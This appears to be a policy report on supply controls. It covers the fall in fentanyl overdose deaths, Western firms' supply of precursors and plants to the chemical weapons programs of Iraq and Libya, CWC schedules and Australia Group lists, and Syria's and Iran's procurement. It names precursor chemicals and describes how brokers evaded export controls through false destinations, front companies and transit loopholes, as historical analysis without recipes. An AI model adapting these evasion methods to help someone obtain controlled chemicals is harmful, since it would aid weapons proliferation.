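Deaths may also have fallen because people used fentanyl more safely. Nabarun Dasgupta, an epidemiologist, says that many people have cut back on fentanyl or stopped using it alone, where nobody can help them. In one set of interviews, 46 of 52 overdose survivors said they had used less, changed how they took the drug or stopped. Dealers may have encouraged this by adding xylazine, an animal sedative that can cause severe wounds. The share of fentanyl powder containing xylazine rose from about 20% in early 2022 to almost 40% within two years. This increase started before the fentanyl shortage, but dealers may later have added more xylazine to stretch their supply. If so, safer use was partly a result of the shortage.

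Mexican producers may have chosen to sell a weaker drug, although GBH's *8 theories why fentanyl deaths are plummeting* (2025) reports that nobody is sure why they changed their mixtures. That choice would not explain the decline in Canada. The civil war inside the Sinaloa cartel, a leading fentanyl producer, began around September 2024, over a year after the turning point. Caulkins thinks later enforcement in Mexico, the United States and Canada may help explain why the shortage has lasted.

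Dasgupta objects more broadly to any single cause. Overdose death rates had peaked in 45 states before mid-2023, so most state declines started before the supposed shock. Midgette and Reuter reply that the downturn sped up those declines and reversed the trend in states where deaths were still rising. In Dasgupta's own data, the sharpest slowdown in every region came in 2024, when fentanyl purity was falling. A shortage combined with more gradual improvements fits the pattern better than either alone.

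### New opioids and sedatives

A fentanyl shortage gives traffickers a reason to switch to opioids made from different precursors. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that nitazenes, a separate family of powerful synthetic opioids, are appearing more often in toxicology reports. Carfentanil, a far stronger relative of fentanyl, is another possible substitute. After China controlled it in 2017, US overdose deaths dipped in 2018 but were rising again by 2019.

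So far, these opioids have not replaced the deaths that fentanyl used to cause. Deaths in the official category for synthetic opioids, which covers more than fentanyl, have fallen steeply. In the earlier formula for net harm, D·h for deaths is well below one. National totals could still hide local outbreaks, or an early rise in a drug that will kill many more people later.

Sedatives have spread further. Friedman and colleagues report that deaths involving xylazine rose to 1.89 per 100,000 people in 2024, and GBH reports that medetomidine, another animal tranquilliser, is also becoming more common. Naloxone does not reverse the effects of these sedatives, and withdrawal from them can be severe. The shortage may have reduced deaths but left some survivors with injuries and dependence that fentanyl alone would not have caused.

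Australia's heroin shortage in the early 2000s had similarly mixed results. Opioid overdose deaths fell by 60%, but methamphetamine use increased. Reuter told Filter that a fair analysis would still find substantial benefits.

### Has the shortage lasted?

The decline in deaths has lasted longer than Reuter and his colleagues expected. Caulkins, who said in 2024 that synthetic drug precursors were easy to make, now calls it a puzzle that traffickers have not found another source. India is an obvious candidate because it also has a large chemical industry. Reuter and his colleagues think producers may have begun to find new suppliers, which would explain why deaths are falling more slowly. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, reports a 12% drop in overdose deaths in the year to March 2026, about half the drop in 2024. Deaths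 rose in 430 counties and fell in 842.

The best recent evidence on supply comes from urine tests of people in addiction treatment. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) found that fentanyl concentrations fell by 38% in the Northeast, 34% in the Midwest and 65% in the South between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. In the West they fell by 59% until the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268%, to about 50% above their starting level. Overdose deaths also began to rise in several western states in late 2024.

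Western users have been moving from counterfeit pills to powder, which usually contains more fentanyl. That change may explain much of the increase, but producers still have to make the extra fentanyl, so those supplying the West have probably found enough precursors again. The lower concentrations elsewhere may therefore now be due as much to weaker demand and other ingredients as to a continuing shortage.

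## How did Western firms supply chemical weapons programs in Iraq and Libya?

Western firms sold Iraq and Libya chemicals, equipment and whole factories that could also be used to make pesticides or medicines. Most of Iraq's purchases were legal until 1984, when Western governments began to control exports. Iraq's established suppliers of the main mustard gas precursor stopped selling that year, but a Dutch broker had taken over the business by the summer of 1985. Libya relied on a West German company that evaded existing controls by pretending its goods were for a factory in Hong Kong.

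### How Iraq bought its program

Iraq began large-scale work on chemical weapons in 1981, soon after its war with Iran started. According to the UN weapons inspectors' *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006), Iraq could not yet make the precursors or processing equipment it needed, so it bought them abroad through a government body called the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. This was a good cover because pesticide factories used similar equipment and materials, and Iraqi farmers needed pesticides.

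Iraq later declared that it had produced about 3,850 tons of chemical agent by 1991. Nearly three-quarters of that was mustard gas, according to figures in the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Chemical Weapons Program Profile*. Iraqi forces used more than 101,000 chemical munitions in combat between 1981 and 1988. Inspectors could not fully verify these totals because Iraq said it had destroyed its production and deployment records.

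The Wilson Center's *We attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us* reports that Iraqi buyers faced no obstacles before 1984. Karl Kolb, a West German laboratory supplier, sold Iraq a complete pesticide plant. According to Zanders (1990), in *Chemical Weapons Proliferation*, Karl Kolb had obtained every export licence it needed, and the CIA thought the company had probably helped Iraq unknowingly. British firms shipped large quantities of precursors to both Iraq and Iran in 1983, which the British government first denied and then admitted.

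The best-documented sale was of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor that also has civilian uses, such as in dyes. In 1983 the Dutch company KBS delivered 500 tons of it to Iraq, according to Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade. The chemical apparently came from the Belgian subsidiary of the American oil company Phillips Petroleum, which supplied the same amount that year through a Dutch firm. Phillips saw documents naming Baghdad as the destination but accepted that the chemical was for agriculture.

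Neither Belgium nor the Netherlands restricted thiodiglycol at the time, and the UN had not yet confirmed that Iraq was using gas. But the size of the order should have raised questions. A Phillips executive later told a Belgian parliamentary committee that agricultural orders for 500 to 3,000 tons of sulphur compounds were not unusual. A US government pesticide researcher doubted that farmers used thiodiglycol at all, and said other buyers bought no more than a few tens of tons at a time.

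### The controls of 1984

In March 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons. That month US officials intercepted a shipment of a nerve agent precursor bound for Iraq, a chemical that American exporters could sell without a licence. Several governments then brought in controls within months:

- **United States.** On 30 March the government barred exports of five chemicals to Iran and Iraq.
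- **The Netherlands.** In April it began to require licences for a short list of chemicals.
- **West Germany.** It began licensing a list of chemicals on 15 May, and chemical plants and equipment on 9 August.
- **Belgium.** On 20 June it began to require licences for five precursors.

These governments and others coordinated their lists through the Australia Group from 1985.

The two companies behind the 1983 sale had stopped supplying thiodiglycol, or were about to, when their governments began requiring a licence. KBS turned down another large order in February or March 1984 on the advice of the Dutch foreign ministry. Phillips ended its deliveries once it learned that Iraq was using mustard gas. Publicity and informal pressure therefore helped cut off Iraq's early suppliers.

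Melchemie, a Dutch trading company, accepted an order for 60 tons of a newly controlled precursor despite repeated government warnings, and sent two 10-ton loads through Italy before deliveries stalled. Dutch investigators raided the company in 1985 after a tip from the CIA. A court fined it 100,000 guilders, about €45,000, and imposed a suspended one-year closure. Melchemie kept selling Iraq other chemicals after its conviction.

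### The broker who took over

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, bought thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan and resold it to Iraq through companies in several countries. The European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010) quotes a Dutch appeal court's finding that Iraq's other suppliers had stopped by the end of 1984 and that Iraq depended on him completely from 1985. His first shipment arrived towards the summer of that year, and by the spring of 1988 he had delivered at least 1,116 tons in 20 shipments.

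Some of van Anraat's supply probably came from Alcolac, an American chemical company. Nu Kraft Mercantile, a Brooklyn firm that did business with him, bought 500 tons of thiodiglycol from Alcolac between November 1987 and March 1988. JTA's *U.S. Firms Linked to Shipment of Lethal Chemicals to Mideast* reports the four shipments went from Norfolk, Virginia, to Antwerp and Rotterdam. Prosecutors charged the organisers with illegal exports to Jordan, but officials believed the chemical was meant for Iraq.

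The original American ban covered only exports to Iran and Iraq, so a seller could avoid it by naming another country as the destination. In August 1987 the United States extended its rules to all but 18 industrialised countries. The Alcolac purchases began three months later, so the wider rule did not stop the trade at once.

Alcolac pleaded guilty to knowingly breaking export law. Italian police arrested van Anraat in 1989 at the request of the United States and seized documents from his home, but he escaped to Baghdad while awaiting trial. American customs officials say he kept buying precursors for Iraq from there. He returned to the Netherlands after the 2003 invasion and admitted in interviews that he had supplied the chemicals, which led Dutch prosecutors to reopen the case.

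In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years in prison, but acquitted him of complicity in genocide. The appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years, and the Dutch Supreme Court then cut six months because the case had taken so long. Prosecutors also tried to recover about €1.1 million in profits. Under the law in force at the time of the sales, the court could take only the profits linked to nine proven gas attacks, and it ordered him to pay €3,493, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*.

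*Trafficking Networks for Chemical Weapons Precursors* (Tucker, 2008) pairs this case with that of Peter Walaschek, a German middleman who arranged precursor shipments to Iran. American prosecutors charged Walaschek with supplying 115 tons of chemicals for making mustard gas. He spent 21 years on the run before Austrian police arrested him in December 2009, when he was travelling on a false Irish passport (The Local, *German arms dealer arrested in Austria*, 2009). Tucker argues that trafficking methods had not fundamentally changed since the 1980s. The long delays in both cases would have done little to deter other brokers.

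Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq* reports that the trial judge said van Anraat could not defend himself by arguing that the attacks would have happened anyway. Under Dutch law, it was enough that his help had made the crimes easier. For export policy, however, it matters a great deal whether Iraq would have found another broker without him. The appeal court noted that many if not all other suppliers had withdrawn under international pressure, so replacing him might have taken Iraq some time. But he made large profits, and somebody else would probably have wanted them.

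An expert told The Hague District Court (2010) that Iraq had declared imports of 3,225 tons of thiodiglycol during the 1980s, including 1,400 tons from van Anraat. Other suppliers must therefore have sold Iraq about 1,825 tons, mostly between 1981 and 1984. Van Anraat's deliveries covered a shorter period. As a rough estimate, he replaced at least three-quarters of the lost trade in this chemical if Iraq would otherwise have kept buying at the earlier rate. The share would be lower if Iraq had wanted to buy more as the war went on.

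### Did the controls slow Iraq down?

Iraq told the UN how much agent it had put into munitions each year. These figures cover mustard gas and nerve agents together.

| Year | Agent put into munitions (tons) | Supply and controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 230 | Western firms sell precursors freely |
| 1984 | 311 | First national controls; early thiodiglycol suppliers stop |
| 1985 | 114 | Van Anraat's first shipment arrives around summer |
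| 1986 | 324 | Van Anraat is the only thiodiglycol supplier |
| 1987 | 1,174 | United States extends its controls to most countries |
| 1988 | 917 | Van Anraat's deliveries end in spring; war ends in August |
| 1989 | None on a large scale | Iraq works on better agents and its own precursors |
| 1990 | 249 | Iraq invades Kuwait in August |

The amount fell by 63% in 1985, the first full year of controls, and had recovered by 1986. A shortage of thiodiglycol may not have caused this apparent delay of about a year. Iraq had filled munitions with only 541 tons of agent of all kinds by the end of 1984, so it probably still had some of the 1,825 tons of precursor it had bought from its early suppliers. A shortage of nerve agent precursors or a change in the army's needs could also explain the drop.

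The delay, whatever its cause, did not limit the harm for long. In 1987, Iraq filled munitions with more than three times as much agent as in any year before the controls could have taken effect. In March 1988, its chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja killed thousands of civilians.

The controls probably had little to do with the poor quality of Iraq's nerve agents. These broke down soon after production, so Iraq could not build up a reserve during the war, although its mustard gas could last for years in storage. The UN inspectors describe the same weakness in the nerve agents Iraq made up to the end of 1984, when the controls were only a few months old, so inexperience and wartime haste are better explanations.

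The controls may have hurt Iran more than Iraq because Iran started later. According to American and Iraqi records, its program began in 1983, only a year before governments began restricting sales to both countries. Iran declared that it had made 24 tons of mustard agents in 1987 and 1988, less than 1% of Iraq's total. That declaration may be incomplete. Iran also said it had never put the agents into weapons, but investigators later linked mustard-filled shells and bombs found in Libya to Iran. Iran also had fewer foreign supporters than Iraq, so export controls can't explain the whole difference.

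### From buying precursors to making them

Iraq responded to its dependence on foreign suppliers by building its own precursor plants. According to the Wisconsin Project, it built and ran several between 1986 and 1990, including three at Fallujah. UN inspectors say Iraq started several projects after 1988 to make critical precursors. Iraq had oil, gas, phosphate rock and sulphur as raw materials, so it had a realistic chance of doing without most imported precursors.

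In *The Genie Unleashed* (1989), Seth Carus of the Washington Institute, a think tank, called efforts to constrain Iraq through supply controls "increasingly irrelevant" because its government was willing to spend so heavily on its chemical weapons program. Iraq had continued to expand the program after the ceasefire with Iran, even as Western governments tightened their rules.

The CIA reached a similar conclusion in an August 1990 assessment quoted in The Black Vault's *Iraq's Chemical Warfare Program*. It predicted that by 1993 Iraq would be able to make nearly all the precursors for large-scale nerve agent production from domestic raw materials. Iraq might then produce about 4,000 tons of nerve and blister agents a year without worrying about most foreign embargoes. That was twice what the CIA thought Iraq had been making at the end of the war.

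Nobody can know whether Iraq would have met that date, because the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991 and UN inspectors then oversaw the program's destruction. The forecast may have been too high. The CIA put output at 2,000 tons a year by the end of the war, but the amount Iraq declared for munitions peaked at 1,174 tons. Part of the gap could be agent that Iraq stored in bulk or did not declare. The prediction about precursors is more plausible than the tonnage forecast because several plants already existed.

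Carus was largely right about controls on precursors but too pessimistic about supply controls in general, because Iraq's new plants also depended on imports. In the Washington Institute's *Preventing Iraq's Rearmament* (1991), Carus himself wrote that West German companies had built plants to make both agents and precursors, and that Iraq would find it extraordinarily difficult to rebuild without foreign suppliers. Foreign companies supplied nearly all of the 553 pieces of production equipment that Iraq admitted using or buying for the program.

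Stricter equipment controls could therefore have delayed Iraq's move to domestic production, even after controls on chemicals had begun to lose their effect. West Germany had required licences for such equipment since August 1984. The United States began complaining about German suppliers to Iraq that year, but Carus reports that the West German government took no serious action and let the suppliers continue for years.

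### The false factory in Hong Kong

Libya built a chemical weapons plant at Rabta while West German controls on equipment were in force. Imhausen-Chemie, a West German chemical company, installed the production system. Its orders came from Ihsan Barbouti, a businessman with close ties to the Libyan leader, Muammar Qadhafi. Many of Barbouti's foreign branches were only mailing addresses. According to Zanders, Imhausen-Chemie and Barbouti's business were both struggling to survive when they signed their contracts in 1986.

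Imhausen gave its Libyan project the same name as a project in Hong Kong, Pharma 150. It built a real factory in Hong Kong, which made the cover much more convincing than a false address alone. In April 1987 it set up a subsidiary with offices in Hong Kong and Hamburg. West German export procedures were simpler for companies with branches abroad.

Other firms then supplied goods for Rabta, some apparently without knowing where the goods were going. Two Japanese companies believed they were helping to build a desalination plant. Salzgitter, a state-owned West German company, said it had supplied pipes and electrical equipment for a medicines factory that Imhausen was building in Hong Kong. It later emerged that Salzgitter and Imhausen had held several meetings about construction in Libya, which makes Salzgitter's explanation hard to believe.

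The goods travelled through European ports. In February 1986 the ship *Wilhelm Schulte* left Hamburg with Hong Kong as its declared destination. It took on chemicals in Antwerp and apparently delivered them, along with building materials, to Tripoli. Investigators believed that Jozef Gedopt, who owned the Antwerp trading company Cross Link, had falsified the freight documents at Barbouti's request.

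The West German government received repeated warnings. Its intelligence service reported in 1980 that Qadhafi wanted a chemical weapons plant and was looking for materials in Europe. In November 1984, after further reports about German firms, the government ordered the licensing office to send it any application to export chemical plant equipment to Libya. The order did not catch exports declared for Hong Kong. An intelligence briefing first mentioned Rabta in June 1987.

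Officials had some reason to hesitate. For more than five years the intelligence service had believed that German firms had equipped a different Libyan weapons plant, near Abu Kammash, and it withdrew that claim only in October 1988. American warnings were also less persuasive because the United States was in a political quarrel with Libya and had bombed Tripoli in 1986. But officials could have investigated Imhausen without being certain what the plant would make.

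American officials first raised Rabta in private. They went public in early January 1989, about 18 months after the German briefing, because West Germany had still not acted. Belgian police arrested Gedopt on 11 January. Belgium could charge him with fraud and forgery but not for his part in the shipments. In June 1990 a court in Mannheim sentenced Imhausen's former head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, to five years in prison.

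The scandal also led Germany to tighten its export controls. Some new controls took effect in April 1989, and the government added another 17 chemicals to the licensing list in October. It promised to punish people who worked on such weapons abroad and to introduce prison sentences of two to 15 years for illegal exports. The ruling Christian Democrats wanted shorter sentences, and parliament had still not passed the main bill by March 1990.

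By then Rabta was working, though badly. US intelligence estimated that it had made up to 30 tons of mustard gas. West German intelligence agreed that the plant had made mustard gas, but said that the Libyans had used makeshift methods that corroded their unsuitable equipment, and that they could not make nerve agents there. In 1987 it had expected Rabta to produce one to three tons of the nerve agent sarin a day starting that September.

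Compared with the 1987 forecast, Libya lost at least two years and got a much worse plant. The exposure in 1989 probably contributed, because German companies officially withdrew and West Germany banned its citizens from working at Rabta, though a former Israeli intelligence chief claimed that dozens of engineers stayed on privately. The forecast may also have been wrong, as the one about Abu Kammash was, so the true delay could be much shorter. The earlier licensing rules probably caused little of the delay, since Imhausen delivered the production system despite them.

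### Laws, inspectors and trade policy

Gaps in the law protected many sellers. By the end of 1986 West Germany had investigated 12 firms suspected of supplying chemical weapons programs, but it had to drop the cases because none of the firms had broken a law. Until December 1989, Belgium required no permit for chemicals passing through its ports. Shippers could enter "Destination sea" on the transit papers, a phrase meant for cargoes such as crude oil that change owners during a voyage. Breaking a Belgian embargo was not a crime in itself, and the licensing office could not refuse an applicant because of a conviction for arms trafficking.

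Where laws existed, too few people enforced them. The West German licensing office had about 80 staff for some 80,000 applications a year, and few of them had technical training. Belgian customs officers physically checked at most 2% of shipments. A Belgian guide for shippers listed Hong Kong alongside Austria and Switzerland, so cargo bound for Hong Kong was unlikely to attract attention.

Some officials did not know which chemicals their own countries controlled. When a Belgian member of the European Parliament asked about controls on precursors, Mark Eyskens, Belgium's economics minister, replied that "T.D.G." stood for tertiary diglycol and needed no export licence. The abbreviation usually stands for thiodiglycol, which Belgium had controlled since 1984.

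Controls were weak partly because of staff shortages and ignorance, but also because governments chose to protect trade. The Dutch economics ministry fought to keep the 1984 control list short, and several chemicals that the foreign ministry wanted to restrict stayed off it. In 1983 the Dutch trade minister, Frits Bolkestein, signed a cooperation agreement in Baghdad when his government already knew that Iraq was using gas. West German law required officials to interfere with business as little as possible. One German court accepted that a company had learned from experience that the government "was not very intent on enforcing controls".

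Stronger laws would have stopped companies that were willing to obey them, as Phillips apparently was. Van Anraat and Imhausen knew they had something to hide, so governments needed inspectors and intelligence to catch them. Penalties also mattered, since Melchemie's fine was small for a trading company and its later sales to Iraq suggest that the conviction did little to deter it.

Quiet diplomacy worked better in one Iranian case. The Dutch subsidiary of a British firm planned to build Iran a pesticide plant that would have handled a nerve agent precursor. After the United States raised the matter through the Australia Group, the Dutch government blocked the sale on the condition that its role stay confidential. Iran then approached Swiss and Italian firms, which also withdrew under American pressure, and by February 1990 European diplomats believed construction had stopped. The United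 States succeeded because it kept acting as Iran turned from one possible supplier to the next. In Iraq's case, governments had cut off the established sellers, but van Anraat kept delivering for almost three years.

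## Have treaty schedules and coordinated export lists kept precursors from weapons programs?

Treaty schedules and coordinated export lists have probably slowed some weapons programs and made them easier to detect, but they did not stop Iran or Syria from buying precursors. Iran bought them from countries outside the Australia Group. Syria bought them from Europe, sometimes with official approval, and from Iran and North Korea. The controls did not affect Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that carried out sarin attacks in 1994 and 1995, because it bought its chemicals domestically.

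### The three schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its 193 members to destroy any they have. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitors compliance. Its *Controlled Chemicals* explains that the treaty sorts monitored chemicals into three schedules, with stricter rules for the more dangerous ones.

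| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Weapon agents and late-stage precursors with little or no peaceful use | Agents and precursors that industry does not make in large amounts | Agents and precursors that industry may make in bulk |
| Example | Sarin | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes | Phosgene, used in plastics |
| National limit | One tonne | None | None |
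| Plants that must file declarations | Nearly all | Above 1 tonne a year, for precursors | Above 30 tonnes a year |
| Plants open to routine inspection | Nearly all | Above 10 tonnes a year, for precursors | Above 200 tonnes a year |
| Exports to non-members | Banned | Banned since April 2000 | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

Members also report their yearly imports and exports of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, country by country, so the OPCW can compare the seller's figures with the buyer's. The figures often don't match, which Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, attribute to clerical errors, poorly informed customs officers and shipments that leave in one year and arrive in the next, among other causes. With so many innocent mismatches, a diverted shipment would be hard to spot.

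In routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors choose Schedule 3 plants partly at random, give five days' notice and normally have only 24 hours on site. They can check that a declared plant is doing what its owner says, but they are unlikely to find an undeclared plant.

The trade bans give countries a reason to join the treaty. But a government that joins in bad faith can buy Schedule 2 chemicals from other members if it accepts declarations and inspections. An Israeli intelligence chief accused Iran of using its membership in this way.

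### What the Australia Group adds

The Australia Group's controls also apply to exports to treaty members. The group's common list of precursors grew from 50 chemicals in 1989 to 91 by October 2025. When the list had 65 entries, 25 were on none of the treaty's schedules (Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt, 2020, *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare Agents*).

Members require a licence to export these chemicals rather than banning exports, and they refuse the licence if they see a significant risk of diversion. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) also commit members to catch-all controls on unlisted items. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item once a member's government has warned of a possible weapons use. An exporter who already knows of such a use must report it, and officials then decide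 whether to require a licence.

The "no undercut" policy is meant to stop a buyer refused by one member from turning to another. If Germany refuses to license a sale, for example, France must consult Germany before approving essentially the same sale to the same buyer, but France can still approve it afterwards. The policy is weaker against programs that buy through several front companies. It also does not cover refusals under catch-all rules, although the group encourages members to tell each other about those. None of these commitments is legally binding.

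### Iran's new suppliers

Iran says it ended its chemical weapons program after the war with Iraq, and it joined the treaty in December 1997. US intelligence believed that the program continued. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Chemical Weapon-Related Efforts* (2019) identifies companies in China, India and Russia as Iran's main suppliers. None of those countries belonged to the Australia Group in the 1990s, so most of Iran's buying was displaced to places where the group's controls did not apply. Some suppliers were in member countries, however, and in 1995 the United States sanctioned an Austrian company and a German one for helping Iran.

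The United States tried to fill the gap with sanctions on foreign suppliers. They typically lasted two years and mainly cut a company off from US government contracts and export licences, which mattered little if it did no business in the United States. In 1997 the US government sanctioned a Chinese company, Jiangsu Yongli, that had reportedly helped Iran build a factory for chemical equipment, and in 2001 it sanctioned the company again, reportedly for getting the factory running. Iran was trying to make what it had been buying, as Iraq had in the 1980s.

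Cooperation with China sometimes worked better. In 2006 Chinese customs officers stopped two tonnes of a nerve agent precursor on its way to Iran, reportedly after a tip from the US embassy.

The CIA reported in 2000 that Iran still depended on foreign suppliers but was "rapidly approaching self-sufficiency". That was 12 years after the Iran-Iraq war ended, so restricted access to Western equipment may have delayed the program considerably, though a lack of urgency in peacetime could also explain the slow progress. Estimates of Iran's stockpile around 2001 ranged from several hundred to several thousand tonnes, but by 2006 US intelligence described only a small secret stockpile and a research program. Either Iran had cut back or the earlier estimates were too high.

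### Syria before and after 2013

Syria stayed outside the treaty until 2013 and never became self-sufficient in precursors. In 1989 CIA director William Webster said West European firms had been "instrumental" in supplying it, according to the Washington Institute's *Syria Chemical Weapons Program Helped By Western Companies Selling Precursor Nerve Agents*.

European sales of dual-use chemicals to Syria continued long after governments had tightened their rules. *Exports of Dual-Use Chemicals to Syria* (Anthony, 2014) reports that European companies exported several of these chemicals with the full knowledge and consent of their governments. Wisconsin Project's *A Resilient Threat* cites exiled Syrian scientists who said that Syria's weapons program imported German products well into the 2000s. These reportedly included two sarin precursors that are on the Australia Group's list but on none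 of the treaty's schedules. The British and German governments told ProPublica that they had no evidence that their countries' exports had ended up in weapons.

Syria used front companies to evade controls, and the Australia Group warned its members about them in 2012. But no list could have prevented the sales that officials approved, because the officials had to judge whether the stated civilian use was believable. Anthony notes that officials rarely block exports that need a licence.

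In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people. Syria then joined the treaty under an agreement between the United States and Russia, and the OPCW announced in July 2014 that all 1,300 tonnes of its declared stockpile had left the country. By then EU sanctions required licences for a wider range of exports to Syria, including isopropanol, a common solvent that is also a sarin precursor.

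Three Belgian companies shipped isopropanol to Syria between 2014 and 2016 without the licences then required. The companies said they had not known about the rule and that customs officials knew about the exports, according to RNZ's *Belgium firms prosecuted over exporting Sarin precursor to Syria* (2018). A Belgian minister blamed false customs declarations that no licence was necessary, according to VRT NWS's *How did Belgian companies flout embargo against Syria?*. The court summons mentioned 96 tonnes, while Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019), a law firm's note on the convictions, gives 168. The court fined the companies about €920,000 but suspended all except €200,000.

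Later export controls could not have prevented Syria's deadliest chemical attack after it joined the treaty. In April 2017, sarin killed about 100 people in Khan Sheikhoun, and international investigators concluded that it was made with a precursor from Syria's original stockpile. Export controls also had little relevance to most of the other attacks. The Wisconsin Project attributes at least 29 attacks to the government from April 2013 onwards, seven with sarin and the rest with chlorine. Chlorine is on neither the treaty's schedules nor the Australia Group's precursor list, because water treatment and much of industry depend on it. The treaty still bans its use as a weapon, as it does for any toxic chemical.

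The switch from sarin to chlorine looks like displacement by product, though giving up the declared stockpile probably did more to cause it than export controls did. Chlorine usually kills far fewer people than sarin, so the switch reduced the harm.

Iran and North Korea, which had no interest in enforcing the controls, also supplied Syria. According to a leaked UN report, North Korea made some 40 shipments to Syria's weapons agency between 2012 and 2017. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new authorities began cooperating with the OPCW, which reported in May 2026 that it had found a significant quantity of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment that inspectors had missed earlier.

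### Aum Shinrikyo's purchases at home

Aum Shinrikyo killed seven people with sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Its front companies bought chemicals from ordinary Japanese suppliers.

Japan had belonged to the Australia Group since 1985, but the group's rules apply only to exports, so they were irrelevant to sarin made inside Japan for the 1995 Tokyo subway attack. Domestic controls might have helped, but the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, and Japan did not specifically outlaw making sarin until after the attack.

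The treaty would have made Aum's production illegal, but its declarations might not have exposed the group's chemical purchases. Producers must declare their Schedule 3 plants, but a company that only buys these chemicals has nothing to declare. Rules like those for sellers of drug precursors would have been more likely to expose the purchases.

### Naming chemicals one at a time

As with drug lists, a close relative of a chemical on a weapons list may be legal to trade. The treaty's schedules partly avoid this problem by covering whole families of chemicals.

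The schedules did not specifically cover the Novichok nerve agents, which the Soviet Union had developed, when attackers used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018. The following year, treaty members added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) notes that this was the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect. The treaty's general ban already made Novichok weapons illegal, but the change brought the listed agents under the treaty's rules on declarations and transfers.

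The Australia Group added Novichok precursors in February 2020, according to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*. But the Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025) still names each precursor individually. Many of its 26 newest entries are closely related chemicals that a single entry for the family might have covered. The list covers different forms of the same chemical, whatever name or registry number the seller uses.

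Costanzi and his colleagues argue for listing more families of chemicals because related chemicals often have similar effects on the body. However, a customs officer can look up a name or registry number but needs to understand chemistry to tell whether an unfamiliar substance belongs to a family. The team proposes software that would convert a name or number into a chemical structure and compare it with the lists. This seems better than leaving families off, provided that customs offices and small chemical companies use the software.

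Better lists would do little about a government that already has the agent or can make it domestically. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with Novichok in August 2020, after the new entries had taken effect.

### The system in 2026 and the argument over fairness

Brockmann found in June 2025 that the Australia Group had gone ten years without a major reform, even though chemical production and research had spread to many more countries. Only Mexico and India had joined since 2007. India's entry in 2018 mattered because it brought one of Iran's former sources of supply into the group.

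The group's influence is wider than its membership of 42 states and the EU. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every country to have export controls, and most countries that have introduced controls since then use some version of the group's lists. Albania and Montenegro formally pledged to follow its rules in 2025, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015.

Australia Group members updated the lists again at their June 2026 meeting and expressed concern about activities in Russia, Iran and North Korea (Australia Group, 2026). They also called for strict export controls on chloropicrin, a Schedule 3 chemical that Russia has allegedly used against Ukrainian troops. Russia, a treaty member with a large chemical industry, does not need to import such a substance, so export controls are unlikely to stop it from obtaining chloropicrin.

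Many developing countries object that the self-selected Australia Group should not decide what everyone else may buy. During the treaty negotiations, non-aligned states argued that Article XI, which protects peaceful trade in chemicals, would prohibit such export barriers between treaty members. China revived the complaint in three UN resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology, which the General Assembly adopted in 2021, 2022 and 2024. No Australia Group member voted for any of them, though India abstained each time. Kazakhstan voted for all three, despite its pledge to follow the group's rules.

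Members argue in the Australia Group's *Relationship with the CWC and the BWC* that licensing helps them meet their treaty duty not to assist anyone's weapons program. Article XI of the CWC rules out only restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken", so the legal argument depends on whether licensing is a way of meeting those obligations. The Group says its measures have little effect on total trade and no commercial purpose.

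The members have the better legal argument, since a government can hardly avoid assisting a weapons program without checking some exports. Their claim about trade is plausible but hard to verify, because they keep their export refusals confidential. It also does not answer the complaint that countries affected by the rules have no vote on them. The complaint also matters in practice, because the controls depend on cooperation from countries outside the group.

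### Who gets the credit?

In 1997 the CIA's director said that about 20 countries had or were developing chemical and biological weapons. The Australia Group named only three countries of concern in 2026, although it said there were others. The two counts are based on different standards, but governments seem to have become less interested in chemical weapons.

Export controls cannot explain all of the decline in chemical weapons programs, because several other things changed at about the same time. The treaty made possession illegal and required members to destroy their stocks. Inspections raised the risk of getting caught, and governments that used chemical weapons faced sanctions or military strikes. The weapons also lost much of their military value as armies acquired better protective equipment and precise conventional weapons. Each of these changes would have reduced the number of programs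 even if export controls had achieved nothing. There is also no comparison group of countries that faced the controls but not the other changes. The Australia Group itself says that licensing is no substitute for the treaties.

There is better evidence that export controls hinder weapons programs and make them easier to monitor than that they stop them. Stopped shipments, such as the one China intercepted in 2006, delay a program and cost it money. Dependence on imports also exposes a program to foreign intelligence services, and King's College London notes that Syria's purchases abroad helped other governments understand what it was building. A country that makes its own precursors leaves fewer traces, so export controls are less useful for both stopping and monitoring its program.

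## Do end-user checks stop diversion?

End-use checks catch some diversion, but the United States does too few of them, and follows up too poorly, to stop it. Nobody has measured how much diversion the checks deter. Trade with Russia since 2022 is the best test of what gets through. Western export bans cut Russia's total imports of restricted goods by perhaps a quarter, but many of the parts it most needs for weapons kept arriving, usually at higher prices.

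### From shipping record to watch list

The Bureau of Industry and Security carries out two kinds of end-use check. Pre-licence checks test whether a buyer is genuine before the goods leave, and post-shipment verifications take place after the goods arrive.

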